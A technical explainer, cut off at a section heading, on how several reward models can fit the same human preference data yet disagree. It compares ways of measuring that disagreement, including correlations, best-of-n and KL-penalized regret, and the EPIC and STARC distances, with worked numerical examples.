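# Estimating how far two plausible reward models disagree on consequential decisions

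## Reward models and why several can fit the same data

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that should reflect how good the response is. Developers of AI language models use these numbers in place of human judgment because training requires scores on far more responses than people could read. To make a reward model, a developer usually starts from an existing language model (the base model), adds a single-number output, and trains it on records of which responses people preferred. Two developers can follow this recipe with the same records and produce models that match those records about equally well but rank new responses differently. Developers then cannot tell from the records alone which model ranks new responses better.

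In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten public reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every one-token response (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Two of the models came from a single developer, who used the same preference data for both (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*), but one started from Meta's Llama 3.2 and the other from Google's Gemma 2. The Llama-based model gave "freedom" 3.359 and "love" 2.281. The Gemma-based model gave "love" 4.344, and "freedom" was not among its listed top responses, the lowest of which scored 3.859. A chatbot trained hard enough against the first model will answer "freedom", while one trained as hard against the second will answer "love" or something close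 to it. The difference matters little here, but it would matter more if the two responses were advice to see a doctor and advice to wait.

### Learning scores from comparisons

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Developers collect comparisons because people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a rater who may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may be sure which of two answers is more accurate. The labels are still judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating them as ground truth.

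The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Read this way, the Llama-based model above predicts that about 75% of raters would choose "freedom" over "love", and the Gemma-based model that at least 62% would choose "love". Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

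L(r) = average over the data of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

A pair scored with a wide margin adds almost nothing to this loss if the order is right and roughly the size of the margin if the order is wrong.

The loss contains only differences between two responses to the same prompt, and this leaves a gap in what the data can fix. Take any reward model r and add a quantity C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). Then

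r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + C(x) − r(x, y⁻) − C(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻),

and the loss does not change. Each training run can settle on its own C(x) for every prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that this makes the minimum or the median of several models' raw scores meaningless. Their remedy adds a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the scores of each pair toward a common centre at zero. Subtracting each model's average over a fixed set of responses to the prompt would serve the same purpose.

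The problem is large in practice. In the ten-model comparison by Christian and colleagues, average raw scores on the "greatest thing" prompt ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, and variances ranged from under 0.001 to about 12. An offset like C(x) explains the differences in average but not in spread. Stretching the scores changes the Bradley-Terry loss, so models with such different spreads either make very different predictions about raters or come from training methods that put scores on another scale. A fair comparison therefore has to adjust for both average and spread.

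### Two ways of using the scores

Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model. For each prompt, the developer draws n responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward score. Only the order of the scores matters, so two reward models that rank the responses in the same order always select the same one.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, raising the probability of responses that score well. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each response a probability π(y | x), and they call its starting version the reference policy, π_ref. Developers usually add a charge for moving away from the reference policy, partly because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data. The quantity to maximize is

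E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence is the average, over responses from π, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they part. A small β makes movement cheap, so it permits stronger optimization.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

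with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy keeps the habits of the reference policy but multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Adding C(x) to every score multiplies every factor by exp(C(x)/β), and Z(x) cancels it. The prompt constant therefore does no harm as long as a developer uses one reward model alone, and becomes a nuisance only when someone compares several.

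By the same formula, a modest disagreement between reward models grows quickly as β shrinks. Suppose the reference policy answers "freedom" and "love" equally often. With β = 0.5, the Llama-based model's gap of 1.078 makes "freedom" about nine times as likely as "love", while the Gemma-based model makes "love" at least 2.6 times as likely as "freedom". With β = 0.1, the ratios become roughly 48,000 to 1 for "freedom" and at least 120 to 1 for "love".

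Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to train a policy on preference data without fitting a separate reward model. The question of which reward model is right remains, because the trained policy implies a reward of its own. Solving the formula for r gives this reward as β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), again up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

KL divergence measures the strength of both uses on the same scale. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. With natural logarithms, this bound is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Earlier papers had treated it as the exact divergence. The bound is close to the true value when every response is so improbable that n draws seldom repeat one,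 as with long free-form answers. It can be far off for short answers. With only two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the bound grows without limit as n increases.

### Many models within a small tolerance

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves behaviour unchanged, but other ambiguities in the reward do affect behaviour. A preference dataset covers a tiny part of all possible responses, and a reward model must extrapolate to the rest. Two models can agree on nearly every recorded pair and still extrapolate differently.

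Statisticians have a general name for this situation. Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four accounts of a killing contradict one another. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, give the standard definition. Start with the model r₀ that has the lowest loss in some class of models H, and choose a tolerance ε. The ε-Rashomon set is

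{ r in H : L(r) ≤ L(r₀) + ε }.

Model multiplicity means that the set has more than one member. A *plausible* reward model is any member of this set, meaning that it fits the available preference data about as well as the best model found so far. Models that differ only by a constant that depends on the prompt should count as one member, since otherwise copies would fill the set. Choosing ε takes judgment, but it makes little sense to set it below the sampling error in the measured loss.

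Nobody can list every neural reward model that fits the data about equally well. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes enumeration as generally intractable, so researchers sample the set, for instance by retraining with new random seeds. Human preference data are noisy, which is a reason to expect a large set. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites proofs, for particular cases, that noisy data tend to admit many models of about equal accuracy. The strongest reward model that Eisenstein and colleagues trained matched the raters' choices on only 71.5% of held-out pairs of chatbot replies.

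In their main experiment, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data to get 25 reward models. At the largest of three sizes, the models averaged 69.2% accuracy on chatbot replies (standard deviation 0.6 points) and 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points). These accuracies are too close to justify choosing one model over another. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size.

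Some of those differences must be harmless, since several of 16 candidates may be about equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". If one model ranks "red" above "green" and another does the reverse, no user loses anything. But equal accuracy does not guarantee that the differences are harmless. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to experiments in which more accurate reward models did not produce better language models after training, so accuracy does not capture everything that matters for optimization. Combining the models, as Breiman suggested, does not fully settle which one to trust either. Many different ensembles may also fit the data well, and *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) observes that the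 ambiguity may then only shift from individual models to ensembles.

### Why plausible models differ

Several reward models can fit the same data partly because there is too little of it. Researchers call the resulting uncertainty epistemic, meaning that more or better data would reduce it. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating this uncertainty, attributes it to training on a finite sample from the vast domain of natural language. Where the comparisons don't determine what a model should reward, its base model may influence the result. When Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings, the two versions ranked value-laden words differently, and the difference shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

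The random seed used in training also affects which member of the Rashomon set a run arrives at, partly by setting the network's initial weights. The differences among the 25 T5 models came entirely from seeds. Such differences provide no information about human values, and a developer can measure them by repeating the run with different seeds. More data would narrow them, because it would leave fewer models for the runs to arrive at.

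Users may also want different things. Suppose half of them prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one and the other half prefer the reverse. If a fraction q of raters prefer y to y′, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the score difference equals log(q / (1 − q)), which is zero for an even split. Collecting more labels would only confirm this. The difference would also be zero if every user were indifferent between the two answers, so it does not show whether users have any preference.

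*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled preferences cannot distinguish unanimous cases from evenly split ones. That seems too strong where many people have labelled similar pairs, because the model learns a larger score gap when labellers agree than when they split evenly. The argument is stronger where each pair has only one label and similar pairs are rare.

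Disagreement among models is thus a poor measure of disagreement among people. With plenty of data on a question that splits people evenly, all plausible models will predict a reward difference near zero and so agree with one another. With no data on a question that everyone would answer alike, they may disagree sharply. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two separately, using the spread across an ensemble of value estimates for epistemic uncertainty and the spread across several people's ratings of the same item for uncertainty about preferences. More labels can resolve the first kind of uncertainty, but handling the second requires a decision about whose preferences should count, or different answers for different users. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), ignoring variation among raters leads to biased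 reward estimates and policies that fit the intended population poorly.

### Language-model judges and written rubrics

By 2026, many rewards come from a general language model that reads a response and grades it. Malik and colleagues rank such judges alongside classic reward models, and models with similar average scores can have different strengths. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a classic reward model, averaged 78.4 on their benchmark, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, averaged 77.7. The classic model scored 12.5 points higher on factual accuracy and 8.2 points lower on mathematics.

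Judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. Rubrics are attractive because they extend reinforcement learning to tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is correct. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) says that "rubrics are quietly becoming reward functions". Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum, Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y), where s is the judge's score on criterion c_k and w_k is that criterion's weight. Developers typically maximize this reward under the same KL penalty as before, so the formula for the optimal policy still applies.

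*MatrixReward* (2026) uses three models, as is typical. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes three to five rubrics for each query, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B judges the responses, and Qwen3-8B learns from the scores. Replacing either the rubric writer or the judge produces a different reward model, which the available data often can't rule out.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested how much the judge matters by training the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same rubrics and each of five judges. Their training method compares each response with others to the same prompt, subtracting the group's average score and dividing by its spread, so a judge that is uniformly stricter or more generous changes nothing. The trained models still differed, scoring from 0.296 to 0.339 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations on which the untrained model scored 0.257. One of the five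 judges also graded that test, which may have skewed the results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with fixed answers, scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406, averaged over five training seeds for each judge.

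## Measuring disagreement by what it costs to act on the wrong model

Liu and colleagues had to train a language model against each of their five judges to learn how much the choice of judge mattered. Comparing reward models' scores directly takes much less compute, but the result depends on how disagreement is measured. Two reward models can select very different responses even if they order 98% of response pairs the same way, or select the same response despite disagreeing on a quarter of all pairs. A developer choosing between reward models mostly needs to know the *regret*, which is the loss, as measured by one reward model, from acting on the other.

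### Scores and rankings

The simplest measure compares the scores themselves. For a set of responses to one prompt, each model's scores are normalized by subtracting their average, which removes the prompt constant C(x), and dividing by their standard deviation. The average squared difference between the two models' normalized scores equals 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the Pearson correlation between their scores, so it carries the same information as ρ. It is 0 for models that agree perfectly, 2 for uncorrelated models and 4 for exact opposites.

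Dividing by the spread separately for each prompt inflates trivial differences to the same size as real ones when all the responses to a prompt are about equally good. A single scale factor for each model, estimated over many prompts, avoids this. But if the developer's training method itself standardizes scores within each group of responses, as the method in the five-judge comparison did, the inflated differences affect training, and the measure should include them.

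Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a measure based on ranks suits it better. The most direct one is the share of response pairs that the two models rank oppositely. Without ties, Kendall's correlation equals 1 minus twice that share. Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it is more sensitive than Kendall's to a response that the two models rank far apart.

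Suppose a language model has produced 100 responses to a prompt. Two reward models, r₁ and r₂, put 99 of them in the same order, but r₁ ranks the remaining response first and r₂ ranks it last. The models disagree only on the 99 pairs that include this response, which is 2% of the 4,950 pairs, so their rankings have a Kendall correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.94. But a developer who keeps the response that r₁ ranks first gets the one that r₂ ranks last.

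Now suppose that the models rank the top 50 responses identically but put the bottom 50 in opposite orders. This flips 1,225 pairs. Kendall's correlation falls to about 0.51 and Spearman's to 0.75, but the best-of-100 choice does not change.

Rank correlations are a poor measure here because they weight every pair equally, while selection depends on the top of the list. In the narrow case of best-of-2, though, the share of pairs that the two models rank in opposite orders is exactly the probability that they select different responses from a random pair.

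### The top choice and its cost

For larger n, the corresponding measure is the probability that the two models pick different responses from the same n candidates. Eisenstein and colleagues used it with n = 16. In the first example, suppose the developer draws n of the 100 responses without repetition, where n is at least two. The models' choices differ whenever the displaced response is drawn, which happens with probability n/100. In the second example, they differ only when every candidate comes from the bottom half.

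Counting different choices still treats a near tie like a disaster. Regret takes account of the difference. For best-of-n it is

regret of r₁ by r₂'s measure = E[r₂(r₂'s choice) − r₂(r₁'s choice)],

where the average runs over draws of the n candidates. The table works this out for both examples, assuming that r₂'s scores rise in equal steps from 0 for its worst response to 1 for its best.

| Candidates (n) | One response displaced: choices differ | One response displaced: regret | Bottom half reversed: choices differ | Bottom half reversed: regret |
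|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.010 | 24.7% | 0.042 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.030 | 5.9% | 0.018 |
| 16 | 16% | 0.152 | under 0.001% | under 0.00001 |
| 100 | 100% | 1 | 0% | 0 |

At n = 2, the second pair of models has about four times the regret of the first. By n = 4, the first pair has more regret, and at n = 16 the second pair's disagreement no longer matters. A claim about how much two reward models disagree is therefore incomplete without the strength of selection.

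Regret also depends on which model the developer acts on, which correlation cannot show because it is symmetric. In the first example, with n = 100, acting on r₁ when r₂ is right loses the full range of r₂'s scores. Acting on r₂ when r₁ is right loses only the gap between r₁'s first and second choices, which is about 0.01 if r₁'s scores also rise in equal steps. A developer with no idea which model is right would do well to follow r₂ here, since the possible loss is about a hundred times smaller.

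Regret is measured in units of r₂'s score, so comparing it across reward models requires a common scale. One option is to divide regret by how much r₂'s own choice gains over a random pick, which gives the share of the available gain that the developer loses. A large difference in score may not mean a large difference in harm, so finding disagreement on consequential decisions also requires weighting prompts by their stakes.

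### Agreement across prompts and agreement within them

Researchers often validate a reward model with one correlation, computed over all prompts and responses together. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested how well that correlation predicts the quality of choices. Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and four candidate responses per prompt from versions of Meta's Llama. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and stored reference scores served as the standard.

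The overall correlation between judge and reference was 0.47, which many developers would accept. Within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average, it was only 0.27. When Landesberg had the judge pick the best of four, its pick matched the reference's top choice 31.6% of the time, versus roughly 25% for a random guess. The judge captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice, a share Landesberg calls *recovery*. With r₁ as the judge and r₂ as the reference, the normalized regret described above is 1 minus recovery, or 79% for this judge.

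The gap arises because most of the variation lay between prompts: 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Some prompts simply drew higher scores for all their responses, and the judge could track that without knowing which response was better. The overall correlation splits into two parts,

ρ = √(b₁b₂) · ρ_between + √(w₁w₂) · ρ_within,

where b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each scorer's variance that lie between prompts, and w₁ and w₂ are the shares within them. Here √(w₁w₂) is √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.22. Agreement within prompts thus contributed about 0.06 of the 0.47. Even a judge that ordered every prompt's responses perfectly would have gained only another 0.16 on the headline figure.

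The danger is even greater when comparing two reward models, because the correlation between their raw scores across prompts partly measures whether the arbitrary constants each model adds for each prompt happen to move together. The correlation can therefore be high when the models disagree about responses, or low when they agree.

Easy comparisons inflate agreement in a similar way. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the similar candidates. A developer who wants to know how two reward models will behave in use should therefore compare them on responses the policy produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* argues that accuracy should be measured this way too, because training applies a reward model only to the policy's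 own outputs on the training prompts.

Ties were another problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of pairs. It agreed with the reference on which response was better in 67.6% of the pairs without ties, but this fell to 55.2%, close to chance, when each unresolved tie counted as half an agreement. Ties matter equally when comparing two judges. If both give two responses the same score, they appear to agree, but the selection is random. Asking GPT-5 directly which of two responses was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on a set of 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, direct comparison did worse than scoring on a stricter best-of-4 test that accounted for token costs.

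Landesberg repeated the main test with five judges on 500 prompts, and the overall correlation exceeded the within-prompt correlation for all five. The strongest judge, GPT-5.2, had an overall correlation of 0.87 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.70, and it recovered 69.4% of the possible gain. For Llama 3.3 70B, the corresponding figures were 0.31, 0.23 and 18.6%. Recalibrating the scores with a function that preserves their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, and the study did not train any policies. But the arithmetic behind the gap between the two correlations applies to any two scorers, including two reward models when neither is the standard.

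### Regret under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning spreads probability over many responses, so its regret needs a different formula. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies that maximize the KL-penalized objective for r₁ and r₂. For one prompt, the value of any policy π by r₂'s measure is

J₂(π) = E_π[r₂(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The formula for the optimal policy, solved for the reward, gives r₂(y) = β log(π₂(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z₂. Substituting this into J₂, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

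J₂(π) = β log Z₂ − β · KL(π ‖ π₂).

The KL term vanishes when π = π₂, which attains the best possible value, β log Z₂. Acting on r₁ therefore loses

J₂(π₂) − J₂(π₁) = β · KL(π₁ ‖ π₂).

In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this identity with any policy in place of π₁, so it also covers a policy whose training stopped early. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses the same kind of gap to assess best-of-n selection on an imperfect reward.

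*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a version of the identity for language models, which write one token at a time. In this version, the loss is the penalty coefficient times the sum of the KL divergences along the response. A developer who has trained both policies can therefore estimate the regret easily by sampling responses from π₁, averaging log(π₁(y | x) / π₂(y | x)) and multiplying by β, without running either reward model. The identity requires π₂ to be optimal for r₂, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well π₂ was trained.

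The same quantity can also be written in terms of the score difference d = r₁ − r₂. Since π₁ is proportional to π₂ · exp(d/β), a few lines of algebra give

β · KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) = E_π₁[d] + β log E_π₁[exp(−d/β)].

When the differences are small compared with β, expanding the logarithm leaves

regret ≈ Var_π₁(r₁ − r₂) / (2β).

Under weak optimization, doubling the disagreement quadruples the loss. The approximation is convenient because it needs only a sample from one policy and two scores per response, but it can mislead, as a small example shows. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equal probability, model r₁ scores them 1 and 0, and r₂ scores them 0 and 1. The policy π₁ then chooses A with probability σ(1/β), π₂ chooses B with the same probability, and the regret is tanh(1/(2β)).

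| β | Probability of A under π₁ | Exact regret | Variance approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | about 1.0 | 0.0009 |

At β = 0.1 the policy almost always answers A, which r₂ scores a full point below B, but the approximation puts the loss a thousand times too low because π₁ has nearly stopped producing B. On the responses that remain, r₁ and r₂ differ by a constant, so their difference has no variance. An auditor who samples only from a strongly optimized policy can thus conclude that two reward models agree when they rank the responses in opposite orders. Estimating the exact formula from a modest sample also tends to give too low a loss, because its last term depends on responses that r₂ scores much higher than r₁ does, and π₁ rarely produces those.

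Hong and colleagues replace the approximation with a proven bound. If r₁ is never below r₂, the regret is at most E_π₁[(r₁ − r₂)²]/β. If the scores are bounded, adding a large enough constant to r₁ always satisfies this condition without changing the policy, but the resulting bound is loose. In the example, r₁ must rise by 1, and at β = 0.1 the bound is then about 40, while the true loss is 1.

A more practical remedy is to sample from the reference policy, before optimization has removed any responses. The developer draws n responses, weights them once in proportion to exp(r₁/β) and once in proportion to exp(r₂/β), and computes β times the KL divergence between the two sets of weights. This is the exact regret for a policy restricted to those n responses. As β approaches zero, each set of weights concentrates on one response, and the result becomes the best-of-n regret for that sample. The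 developer can therefore reuse the same scored sample for every strength of optimization, but cannot use it to detect disagreement about responses the reference policy produces too rarely to appear in it.

The scale of the scores affects this kind of regret even when the models rank all responses the same way. Suppose r₂ scores A and B as 1 and 0, r₁ scores them 2 and 0, and β = 1. Training on r₁ yields A 88% of the time instead of 73%. Measured by r₂, this adds 0.15 to the reward but 0.22 to the KL penalty, for a regret of 0.07. That regret is a real loss if the penalty represents actual harm from leaving the reference policy. A developer who added the penalty only to keep training stable should look at the reward part separately. Training on a model whose scores barely separate the responses has the opposite problem and misses most of the possible gain. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good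 Teacher?* proves that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives likely responses scores that are too close together.

### EPIC and STARC

All of these regrets depend on how the reward models are used. Researchers in reinforcement learning have looked for a general distance between two reward functions that would bound regret without any training. They consider an agent that takes an action a in a state s, moves to a new state s′ and collects a reward R(s, a, s′), with each later reward discounted by a further factor γ.

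Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It begins by removing *potential shaping*, a change to the reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. Along a path these additions cancel one another until only the value at the starting state is left. No action can affect that value, so shaping never changes which policy is best. To remove it, EPIC replaces each reward with

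C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions picked at random. If shaping raises or lowers R at some state, the averages shift by the opposite amount. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, which ignores differences of scale, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent reward functions have distance 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

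When a chatbot gives one response to each prompt, the prompt is the starting state and shaping amounts to the prompt constant C(x), so EPIC becomes the within-prompt correlation on a different scale. Landesberg's judge, with a correlation of 0.27, would have an EPIC distance of about 0.6 from the reference. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise shows that a plain correlation is enough for rewards that depend only on the final state.

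What EPIC adds to a correlation is a guarantee. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret under R₁ of following the best policy for R₂ is at most

16K · ‖R₁‖₂ · EPIC(R₁, R₂) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R₁‖₂ measures the size of the rewards. The number K describes coverage: no step may be more than K times as likely under either optimal policy as in the data used to compute the distance. With data spread evenly over a small grid world, K is manageable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and an even spread would make K about that large. Using samples from the reference policy helps, since K then corresponds to the largest factor by which optimization raises the probability of any response. Best-of-n can raise it by a factor of at most n. Under a KL penalty, however, the factor can grow exponentially as β shrinks.

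Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, objected that EPIC bounds regret relative to the size of the rewards rather than the range of results that policies can actually achieve. Their alternative, Standardised Reward Comparison, follows the same steps as EPIC. It removes potential shaping and any change that only shifts reward among the possible next states without altering the average, divides each adjusted reward function by its overall size, and measures the distance between the two results. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

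STARC distances bound worst-case regret from above and below. Suppose R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most a constant U times the distance, where the loss is measured under R₁ as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. For some such pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the distance. Worst-case regret is therefore low if and only if the distance is small. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance relative to a specific environment.

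To test how well the distances predict regret, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, and a comparable STARC distance reached 0.856. This setting was favourable because the distances could be calculated exactly. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, the researchers had to estimate the distances from samples. The estimate was about 0.9 for two reward functions whose true distance was 0, and 1.7 for a reward and its exact negative. The estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly, but their magnitudes were not very informative.

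Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, explain why reward distances are hard to compute in large environments. Exact EPIC needs the reward of every possible step, and missing steps distort the averages that remove shaping. The best STARC distances need value functions, which give the expected future reward from each state, and computing those can take nearly as much computation as the training the distance was meant to avoid. If each token counts as a step, language models are an extreme case. Every possible partial response is a state, so any sample covers almost none of them, and estimating the value of just one means completing it many times.

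Treating the whole response as a single action removes most of this computation but does not fix the guarantee. If the earlier two models, which differ on one displaced response, score N responses in equal steps, their correlation is 1 − 6/(N + 1). The most common STARC distance, which uses root-mean-square differences, therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, while the best-of-N choice still loses the full range of scores. The constant U must then be at least √((N + 1)/12), which is about 3 for 100 responses and 289 for a million. A version of STARC that uses the largest difference instead of the average avoids this problem, but sampling cannot find the largest difference over all possible responses.

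These distances also account for uses that a developer may never intend. With even coverage of 100 responses, the EPIC distance is 0.35 for the models with the reversed bottom half and 0.17 for those with the displaced response, the opposite order from their best-of-100 regret. That order is reasonable if the policy might have only the bottom 50 responses to choose from. When the language model and n or β are known, computing the regret directly is easier and more informative.

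### Low test error with high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on held-out data. Skalse and colleagues give the basic reason this is not enough. A test set measures accuracy on the distribution it came from, and optimization moves the policy away from that distribution. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) shows that in KL-penalized training, a small squared error on the reference policy's responses limits the trained policy's loss only under an additional condition on how well those responses cover what the trained policy will do.

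For best-of-n a simple argument shows how the guarantee weakens. When r₁ and r₂ pick different responses, r₁ scores its own pick at least as high as the other. The loss by r₂'s measure can therefore be no larger than the two models' score differences on those two responses, added together. Both responses are among the n candidates, so the average loss is at most

n · E_ref|r₁ − r₂|,

that is, n times the average score difference on the reference policy's responses. An average difference of 0.002 limits the loss to 0.032 when n = 16, but at n = 10,000 it allows a loss of up to 20 points.

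Such a loss is easy to construct for training as well. Suppose the reference policy produces a bad response once in 10,000 samples. Model r₁ scores it 10, r₂ scores it −10, and both give 0 to everything else. The average score difference is 0.002, and a test set of 1,000 sampled responses has only about a 10% chance of containing the bad one. With β = 2, the optimal policy for r₁ produces the bad response 1.5% of the time. With β = 1, it produces the bad response 69% of the time and the average score under r₂ falls by 6.9 points, although the test error is the same for both values of β.

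Real training may never get that far, because it can reinforce only the responses it samples. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified class of policies, errors on sufficiently improbable responses hardly affect the result of training. However, the probability threshold in the proof shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The proof is compatible with the calculation above because it describes how far training gets in a limited time, rather than where it would end with unlimited time.

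Some errors in a reward model can help training. If a mediocre response is much more likely than the best one, training first concentrates on the mediocre response and can stall there. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Lowering the mediocre response's score to −1 was an error by any standard test, but the policy then reached the best response sooner. Regret computed from the optimal policies misses such effects, so it indicates what a reward model encourages but only partly predicts what a training run will produce.

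Shang and colleagues then checked how well accuracy predicts the outcome of training. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Ignoring errors on responses that scored below the policy's average, which training would make less likely anyway, usually raised the correlation, but not above 0.4.

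Accuracy is a better guide when the reward model is used to select among responses. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark strongly predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, they found that it was also important whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family, which a test of the reward model alone cannot measure.

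## Building a set of plausible reward models

A developer needs at least two reward models to calculate the regret between them. The direct way to get more models is to repeat the training, but training twenty models takes twenty times as much compute as training one. Researchers have therefore developed methods that need less compute because they reuse most of a trained model and vary only part of it. The parts that the models in such an ensemble share limit how much disagreement they can reveal.

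| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | Cost | What the spread mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fine-tuning seeds | Starting weights of the output layer, order of the data | Base model, data | A full training run per member | Choices that the data leave open |
| Resampled data | The comparisons each member learns from | Base model | A full training run per member | Luck in which comparisons the developer collected |
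| Heads on a frozen model | Output layers | All other layers | One training run plus a small layer per member | Doubt about how to weigh given features |
| LoRA adapters | Small corrections in many layers | The base model's own weights | A small adapter and a scoring pass per member | Doubt about features and their weights, within a narrow range |
| Dropout | Units switched off during scoring | Trained weights | One training run, repeated scoring | Sensitivity to missing features |
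| Laplace approximation | Weights close to one trained solution | Everything outside the chosen layers | One training run plus a matrix calculation | How tightly the data determine those weights |
| Predicted mean and variance | Nothing | The whole model | One training run | Noisy labels and differences among raters |

All but the last of these methods aim at epistemic uncertainty. Researchers call the noise in the labels themselves *aleatoric* uncertainty.

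### Training several copies

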